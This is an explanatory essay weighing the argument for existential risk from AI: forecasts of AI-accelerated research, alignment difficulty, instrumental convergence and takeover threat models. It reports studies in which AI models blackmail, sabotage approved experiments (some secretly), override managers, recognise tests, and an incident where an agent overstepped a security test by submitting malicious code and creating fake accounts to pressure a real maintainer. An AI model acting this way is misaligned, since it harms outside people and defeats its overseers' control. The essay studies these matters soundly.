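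Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. In the model Tadepalli uses,

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment computing power)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, computing power supplies 45% of the increase on a log scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. The difference matters for forecasting, even though one could argue that AI still caused the increase indirectly by leading the company to buy the extra machines. A company can copy an AI researcher almost instantly, but it has to pay for chips and wait for data centre construction, and a government could restrict both.

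Few forecasters had expected so much acceleration so soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, reacted most strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

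They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They define this as the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the team's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The dates are fairly close, but nearly all the methods start from data about one company. Some also depend on METR's estimate of acceleration, so an error in that estimate would make several of the dates wrong.

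In an essay published the same day, Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improvement seriously but distrust this kind of evidence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict this. An agent that fails to write a good paper could still speed up a laboratory a lot by writing code and running experiments that humans have chosen. More tests of open-ended research would help show whether it could also replace those humans.

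Someone can also believe in rapid acceleration without thinking the present danger is high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why self-improvement might slow down

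Besides questioning the quality of recent measurements, Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024). He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect the growth to slow.

The most important reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If half the time in a project goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast coding only doubles the project's speed. Chips and energy have physical limits too.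 And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvement in results, so faster growth in the inputs to AI may not produce an explosion of intelligence.

Cotra's calculation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so this is partly a disagreement about magnitudes. A simple growth model shows what it turns on. Let A be the quality of AI software, L the amount of research labour, a the return to labour and b the rate at which further improvement gets harder. Then

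growth rate of A = k × L^a / A^b

Once AI does the research, suppose the effective amount of labour rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A (and absorbing the constant into k) gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if a is smaller. With a at 0.5, for example, software ten times as good would improve about 58% faster if b were 0.3, but about 37% more slowly if b were 0.7. Nobody knows either value well, and a small error in one can change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

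Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that progress must slow down immediately, but much weaker evidence against Thorstad, who disputes claims of growth sustained over several orders of magnitude. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, premise 1 could still be true, because an agent can be capable in Carlsmith's sense without improving itself. Slower self-improvement would mainly give people more time to notice and respond to failures.

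### Incentives to build agents

Few of Carlsmith's reviewers thought premise 2 unlikely. Those with doubts usually argued that companies could get the same benefits from specialised tools that don't plan or understand their own situation.

That doubt is harder to maintain in 2026, at least about planning. To complete a software task that takes an expert three hours, an AI system has to choose a series of steps and change them when something fails. Customers are also paying more for AI. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Those figures don't separate agents from chatbots, so they show demand for capable AI in general.

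The AI companies' own use of agents is stronger evidence. If Anthropic's staff really get close to twelve times as much done, a rival that gave up agents would soon fall behind. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of its milestones by this sort of incentive, as the moment when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before that update.

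Strategic awareness is less settled. An agent can repair a program without knowing what it could gain by controlling the company's servers. But some of the work on Carlsmith's list, such as business strategy and persuasion, is difficult to do well without understanding who has power and how they might use it, and buyers will prefer systems with that understanding. Slow adoption might keep those systems away from banks and power grids for years. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team all want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own, a precaution that would have little point if nobody had a reason to give it that control.

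## Whether AI systems can be given the aims people intend

Premise 3 is that aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to deploy. An aligned agent here is one that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it receives after deployment. Either better training or better testing could make the premise false.

The standard for alignment is lower than it may sound. Carlsmith does not count a trading system as misaligned if it loses money by misjudging a share price, because it was trying to do what its designers wanted. A system that cuts off a town's electricity because of a flaw in its aims is misaligned, but premise 3 covers it only if it also tries to gain or keep power, for example by resisting the engineers who want to replace it. An aligned agent doesn't have to share its designers' values either, so a cleaning robot can be aligned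 without having any opinion on its owner's politics. Premise 3 requires only what Carlsmith calls practical alignment, which covers the inputs a system will actually receive, rather than full alignment, which covers every input that the laws of physics allow.

### The pessimistic case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for pessimism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write about superintelligence, which would outdo every human at almost every mental task. Carlsmith's premises cover much weaker agents, so a reader could accept the book's argument and still doubt premise 3.

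The argument starts from how engineers make a language model, which is by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can look at the finished numbers and see what the model is aiming at. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports that the book compares the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. In the earlier vaccine example, an agent that wanted patients to recover would earn the same rewards as one that wanted a high recorded success rate, as long as the records were accurate.

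Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained agent to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores in training. *The Problem*, from Soares's institute MIRI, illustrates this with food. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving offspring, but people came to want sugar and fat. Those tastes led them to nourishing food until someone invented junk food. Likewise, a slightly wrong aim may cause no trouble until conditions change, as they do when a large gain in capability gives the agent options it never had in training.

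Developers also have to test their methods before an AI is able to kill everyone, and the methods have to keep working afterwards. The book's online supplement, reproduced in the discussion under a blog post about the book, compares this to making your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob has no army in the town, and the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of how he would rule a country. If developers wrongly conclude from a similar test that a superintelligence is safe, it may kill them before they can design a better test.

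MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* sees the core of the argument as the claim that nobody can predict what AI will do once it is much more powerful than it was in training, and finds Yudkowsky's confidence unjustified. Unpredictability makes a bad outcome nearly certain only if most unintended aims are dangerous, and proponents use instrumental convergence to argue that they are.

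### Replies to each step

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and he accepted that a very wide range of motives could lead a capable system to do well in training. But he considered natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because nobody steered it, and thought animal breeding was a better one. If people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thought, those humans would probably remain so across the present range of human behaviour. He expected the process to fail eventually, though perhaps only at abilities far beyond those of current humans.

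In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, compares AI to Microsoft Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code and which nobody fully understands, though people still use it and shape it. The comparison is better evidence that AI can be useful than that it can be safe, since attackers keep finding flaws in Windows that its makers missed.

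Christiano and Barak both doubt that AI will face a sudden change of conditions. They argue that developers train systems continuously as they improve, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. A reply to Barak says that gradual progress still leads to conditions in which a failure would kill whoever observes it, so alignment methods must work there too. Another participant answers that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is true, but the machine has no reason to behave differently in Australia, whereas an AI with hidden aims might have one once it could get away with pursuing them.

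Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that alignment has to work the first time failure could be fatal, but Christiano argues that people can learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures before then. Barak also expects increasingly large failures long before one could kill everybody. He thinks that if people do fail, they will have had "many shots and missed them all".

A thought experiment in the discussion shows how gradual progress could still give little warning. Suppose an agent's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. It would behave perfectly for 22 days. If its developers could fool it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, so getting the warning would mean taking an 18% risk of losing everything. Barak objects that there will be many copies of many companies'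 systems, so some should try too early and get caught. That seems right if the agents' judgements vary, but less so if they share the same aims and are willing to let a later model act for them.

Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The second question belongs to a later stage of the argument, but the other two bear directly on premise 3. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, and its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus found that implausible. When Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in the computer-checked proof described earlier, Anthropic was already running alignment tests during training and publishing experiments on its models' failures. The story was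 therefore too pessimistic about how much developers would test, though it could still be right that the tests would reveal little.

### Design or emergence

The guests on the Lex Fridman podcast disagree about a similar question. Koçak and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately break what each guest said into premises, then had GPT-4.1 combine the results. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They also filled in unstated premises, assuming that the speaker was being coherent. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of premises and had no reservations about 196.

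The models then compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from different speakers. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and identified the disagreements in each pair that would remain even if the others were settled. On average, causal claims made up 40% of these root disagreements and 29% of the premises, forecasts made up 26% and 11%, and present facts made up 19% and 39%.

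Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute about existential risk as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to regard AI as something its makers design and can therefore anticipate and control. Six optimistic chains relied on the idea that AI, being designed rather than evolved, lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee, and fourteen of their chains featured a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. The models grouped the arguments on each side, but the researchers matched the two sides by hand, so "design versus emergence" is partly their interpretation.

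The contrast can also exaggerate how much people disagree about premise 3. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. But practical alignment doesn't require a permanent guarantee, so premise 3 could be false even if he is right. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. His argument is mostly about defending people against dangerous systems, so he could be right even if aligned systems are very hard to build.

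### Training misbehaviour away

Experiments can show whether training changes only the behaviour it targets or something more general. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. They put it in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime, and measured how often it did. Then they trained copies of the model on different examples. (A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of one.)

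| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

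Examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of reasoned examples with less than a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written description of its character.

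In another experiment, training a model on documents about that description and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the company's test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

The same research also shows that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such narrow training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

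Other experiments have found that problems persist after attempts to fix them. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide this misbehaviour, which then reappears only in certain contexts.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in fourteen leading models. They ran one simulation 20 times on each of twelve models. In it, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company whose managers had approved an experiment over its objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. The only other model to interfere secretly was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which did so once. But each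 of the eleven models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro openly overrode its managers in between 2 and 13 runs.

Lynch and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures and adjusted them against particular models, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in real use or which company's models are safest. Gemini also said in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. And 20 runs can easily miss a rare fault. A model that sabotaged the experiment 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of a clean record:

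0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

### How each side reads the results

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical training in how to behave ended up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were meant to be. A pessimist can say that this is a small example of the book's first step, since the same training in behaviour produced different aims. An optimist can reply that the researchers chose the documents and so had a way to influence the aims.

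Good test results divide people for a different reason, which a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that training has instilled the intended aims in a model and a 50% chance that it has only taught the model to pass tests. Both think that a model with the intended aims would pass a new test 95% of the time. The optimist thinks that a model with the wrong aims would pass 30% of the time, and the pessimist thinks it would pass 90% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the intended aims becomes

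Optimist: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

Pessimist: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Neither has made a mistake. They disagree about how well a misaligned model can hide, and the test result can't settle that. But an optimist who is reassured when the model passes also has to take a failure seriously, and a failure should lower the optimist's probability to about 7%. So anyone who finds Anthropic's falling blackmail rates very reassuring should be quite alarmed by secret sabotage by a model from another leading company, at least about that company's methods.

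Conversely, it isn't clear what would reassure pessimists. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the book for relying on analogies instead of testable premises. When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change pessimists' expectations, one participant said that models should almost never fail safety tests they are capable of passing. Another warned that falling failure rates would look like progress whether or not they were. One of Barak's co-authors expected observed misbehaviour to drop to zero by default as models got better at recognising tests. Evidence about a model's internal workings might satisfy more people. The participant who asked for fewer failures said they would alternatively accept a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, though even that probably wouldn't have changed their overall view.

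### Difficulty, time and competence

MIRI expects that AI can in principle be built without the faults it describes, but it sees extraordinarily low odds of achieving alignment if superintelligence arrives within a decade, and it doesn't think AI companies are taking the problem seriously enough. Its pessimism therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem, the time available and the competence of the people working on it. Yampolskiy's pessimism depends mainly on the difficulty, so more time would not help much.

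Christiano shared much of MIRI's pessimism about how competently people would handle alignment. Companies can sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so he feared nothing would force them to solve it in time, and he thought people might fail even if the problem turned out to be easy. But he thought nobody knew how hard it was. In his view, society had put very little effort into it, and MIRI's failures were weak evidence that it was hard, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is, and in particular about how much people could learn from weaker systems.

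As AI research speeds up, the dispute depends more on whether alignment research can keep up. Christiano expected that AI able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up work on alignment. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether alignment research has sped up too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. If that is true of alignment, faster research could advance both alignment and capabilities, but if not, it would mostly shorten the time left to solve alignment.

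*How hard a problem is alignment* considers how much should depend on the difficulty of alignment. If the problem is about the size of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, governments and companies could afford to solve it. If it is close to impossible, the only sensible course is to stop before building AGI. But premise 3 could be true even if the problem is Apollo-sized, if a company could spend a small fraction of that amount to build a misaligned agent that customers wanted.

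## Whether misaligned AI would seek power

Premise 4 is that some deployed agents will try to gain or keep power that nobody meant them to have, because their aims are flawed, and will together cause more than $1 trillion in damage. Carlsmith thought this much more likely than the superforecasters did. The premise assumes that alignment has already proved hard, so it concerns what agents with unintended aims would do.

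An expensive mistake doesn't count as power-seeking. Suppose an AI bookkeeper pays an invoice twice because it misreads a date. The company loses money, but the bookkeeper gains nothing from the error and accepts a correction. Now suppose the company scores the bookkeeper on how few of its payments the accountants reverse, and the bookkeeper moves the payments to an account the accountants can't open. This is power-seeking, because the bookkeeper takes control from the accountants to raise its score. Leaving reversals out of the score would help to tell the two cases apart. A bookkeeper that hid payments to raise its score would no longer have a reason to, but one that misread dates would keep misreading them.

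### The argument in steps

Instrumental convergence is the main reason for expecting misaligned agents to behave like the bookkeeper that hides payments. The argument goes roughly like this, with the steps that skeptics most often deny marked as disputed:

1. The agent has stable goals about how the world will turn out, months or years ahead. (Disputed)
2. Its plans take in the whole world, including the people who could retrain it or switch it off. (Disputed)
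3. For most goals it might have, the agent will do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goals, and gains money, information and computing power.
4. It therefore has a reason to gain those things and to resist correction.
5. That reason outweighs the cost of trying, the risk of failure and everything else the agent cares about. (Disputed)
6. It therefore seeks power when it gets the chance.

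People who deny that AI will have stable long-term goals usually think of it as a tool. One expert in Field's survey wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A model that answers a question and stops has no use for power next year. An agent that works on a task for a day is a harder case, because it has a reason to avoid interruption until it finishes, but not obviously a reason to prepare for the next decade.

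Doubts about whether AI will plan over the whole world are easy to count twice. Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2 already assume agents that understand the people and institutions around them, which excludes programs like AlphaGo that model only a game. A skeptic who assigns those premises a lower probability because AI may lack that understanding shouldn't also lower the probability of premise 4 for the same reason.

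Thorstad focuses on whether power would be worth what an agent would have to give up for it. He thinks showing that power would be useful to agents isn't enough to show that they would seek it, because they have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Several well-known researchers debated this publicly in 2019, after Yann LeCun posted on Facebook an article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The article argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion.

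Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, answered with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 1% and nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the robot will press it. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation. He emphasised that the robot needs "no built-in survival instinct" (quoted on the French site Parlons Futur).

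LeCun mainly disputed the relevance of the mathematics. He thought that people able to build such a machine would also have the sense to give it safeguards, and could add more if it misbehaved. The toy problem can represent a safeguard as a penalty. If the robot gets 100 points for fetching coffee and loses 5 for disabling someone, it will leave the person alone as long as the chance of being switched off is below 5%.

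So each man's claim was right for the robot he described. The remaining dispute is whether designers can think of the penalties that matter, and make them large enough, before a robot finds a way around them. For example, a penalty for disabling people doesn't stop a robot from hiding the switch. This dispute is mostly about how hard alignment is, although LeCun and Zador began by arguing about drives. A later *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* found that few people had changed their minds and that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

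### What philosophers have proved

Russell chose his robot's goal to make the point, so testing the general thesis requires asking what agents with many different goals would do. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that anyone who says power promotes most goals must also explain what it means to promote a goal.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to work out how an agent would choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds that rationality alone biases the agent towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that keep its desires the same. But he does not think that agents converge on seeking power. He also warns that if "power" just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition.

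Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. He imagines an agent facing a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each way of acting gives every outcome some probability. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of these probability distributions.

The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it weights the value it places on each outcome by that outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Tarsney selects those values at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of values, and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes. Earlier theorems about power-seeking assumed much more, for example that the agent collects rewards step by step or that the world divides neatly into regions.

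He then proves several results about a choice between two positions:

- If one position offers everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. It isn't certain to, because it may have no use for the extra options.
- If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, as extra money might, the agent almost certainly chooses it. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.
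- If the positions give control over different outcomes, the wider range may be more attractive on average, but sometimes it gives no advantage at all.

The conditions for the strongest result rarely hold in practice, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict which one a random agent will prefer. His proof uses a choice between two options, which are simple to describe when there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected utility available to two agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

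| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three | 1 | 0.83 |
| Wants one outcome and cares nothing for the other three | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Given a choice between protection from disaster and help with a long shot, an agent that is easy to please prefers the protection, while one that is hard to please prefers the help. Ranking the two options by how much power they give can't predict both choices, so forecasting what an AI will do in such a situation requires knowing something about its goals.

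There is one prize that almost every agent in Tarsney's framework would find attractive, which is absolute power, or something close to it. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best, whatever that is. Whether it would try depends on the risk. Let absolute power be worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0, and leaving things as they are v. If its chance of success is s, trying is worthwhile when

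s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 > v

which is simply s > v. An agent that already gets 90% of what it wants should try only if it is more than 90% sure of success, whereas one that gets 20% should try at anything above 20%.

If banks, governments and rival AI systems make a takeover unlikely to succeed, they also give a misaligned agent less reason to attempt one. A person who trusts those defences should therefore assign a lower probability to premise 4 as well as premise 5. Tarsney similarly says that his results would be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous.

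Southan, Ward and Semler reject a more specific part of the thesis. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment when the agent fails to take the means to a goal it has. This is compatible with Gallow's bias towards keeping desires, because even if giving up a goal is rational, an agent that cares about the future may still prefer not to let engineers change what it will work for tomorrow. But if the timing argument is right, intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will resist retraining.

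### Whether dangerous goals are rare or common

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Developers choose the training, and they may manage to instil an aversion to seeking power. His results concern what to expect if one knows nothing about an agent's goals, but people who disagree about AI usually think they know something about the goals it will have.

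The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about how often an AI would have goals that could lead to everyone's death. The concerned participants thought such goals would be common. In their view, even if an AI didn't hate people, they would be in the way of almost any goal it pursued on a large enough scale, either because they might switch it off or because they use land and energy that it needs. The skeptics thought such goals would be rare, since few aims require killing everyone and an AI with odd aims might do limited damage or leave people alone.

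Part of this dispute is about whether to consider all possible goals or only those that training tends to produce. Most possible goals could be dangerous if an agent pursued them without limit, but most goals that come from training on human writing and feedback are not, just as most possible strings of letters are gibberish but few library books are. The skeptics' view is easier to defend if training keeps an agent's goals close to the intended ones. The concerned participants could be right even if only some goals differ from what was intended, provided that a small difference becomes serious in a very capable agent.

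The camps were also arguing about extinction or collapse, which takes more than a desire for power. Tarsney gives an example in which people have power without taking it from each other. A group of friends orders a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any topping someone else suggested, so everyone has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does come at the expense of another's, but Tarsney leaves open how often gaining power requires taking it from others. An AI might secure its position by making itself useful, or it might decide that killing its possible opponents was safer. The proofs don't settle which is more likely.

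### Whether skeptics have heard the argument

The skeptics' doubts would carry less weight if they had never encountered these ideas, and Field found some evidence that unfamiliarity helps explain their doubts. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some AI safety researchers. About 10% responded. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part, so AI researchers as a whole could know even less about it than his sample did.

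According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and about 16% more knew a little about it.

People in the cluster that saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that it would have no drives of its own, that its users could switch it off and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the cluster that saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should worry. The table gives average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

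| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups gave surprisingly similar responses to the first statement, the one closest to instrumental convergence. Just over half of all respondents agreed with it, including many who can't have known the term. The groups differed much more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI, which belongs to the next stage of the argument. The sample included very few safety researchers, so the averages are rough, but they don't suggest that the other experts are unworried because they are unfamiliar with instrumental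 convergence.

Familiarity with the concept was weakly associated with greater concern. Its correlation with the view that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among those who knew the concept well, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field also tested whether information would change people's minds by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely moved, and he couldn't show that the warnings had any more effect than the article. But a reading of less than five minutes is a weak test, and newcomers at the Harvard event described earlier became more worried after hearing the case at length.

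The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration are a better test, because they could list the main arguments for concern accurately and still barely changed their estimates. Unfamiliarity can't explain their skepticism. But nearly all of them were superforecasters rather than AI researchers, so unfamiliarity could still explain some of the skepticism among Field's respondents. For example, a machine-learning professor who has never heard of instrumental convergence might change their mind after learning about it.

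### An attack during a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

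The model had stated that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If it had simply been misinformed, the attack would look more like the misread invoice than like power-seeking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation without internet access. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four, the model usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it returned to its task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

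The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

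That is a problem for LeCun's position, because the task already had limits and the model reasoned its way past them. It is also a small example of an agent gaining access and influence to achieve something else. But the goal came from the testers and would have ended with the test. Evidence of a lasting aim would be, for example, the model keeping its access after finding the data, working towards the same hidden end across unrelated tasks, or doing a task badly now to gain more influence later. The experiments weren't designed to test for any of these.

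In 100 simulated security scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often, but they also recognised alignment tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better aims and how much from recognising tests more often.

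Premise 4 does not strictly require AI agents to have aims that outlast their tasks. Thousands of agents that overstep their limits to complete difficult tasks could do a great deal of damage without such aims. It is harder to see how these agents would take power from humanity permanently, because people could interrupt them one task at a time. An agent with a lasting aim would have a reason to hide its failures, wait for a better opportunity and prevent people from switching it off.

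## Whether people would lose control, and what would follow

Premise 5 is that AI systems' power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Premise 6 is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Both assume that misaligned agents have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. Premise 5 contributed more than any other premise to the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and those of Good Judgment's superforecasters.

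People can reject this stage of the argument for different reasons. Some expect society to notice the danger and respond in time. Some think people would defeat AI even if they responded late. Others think AI could win without killing everyone, and they may not consider that outcome a catastrophe.

### Whether people would notice and respond

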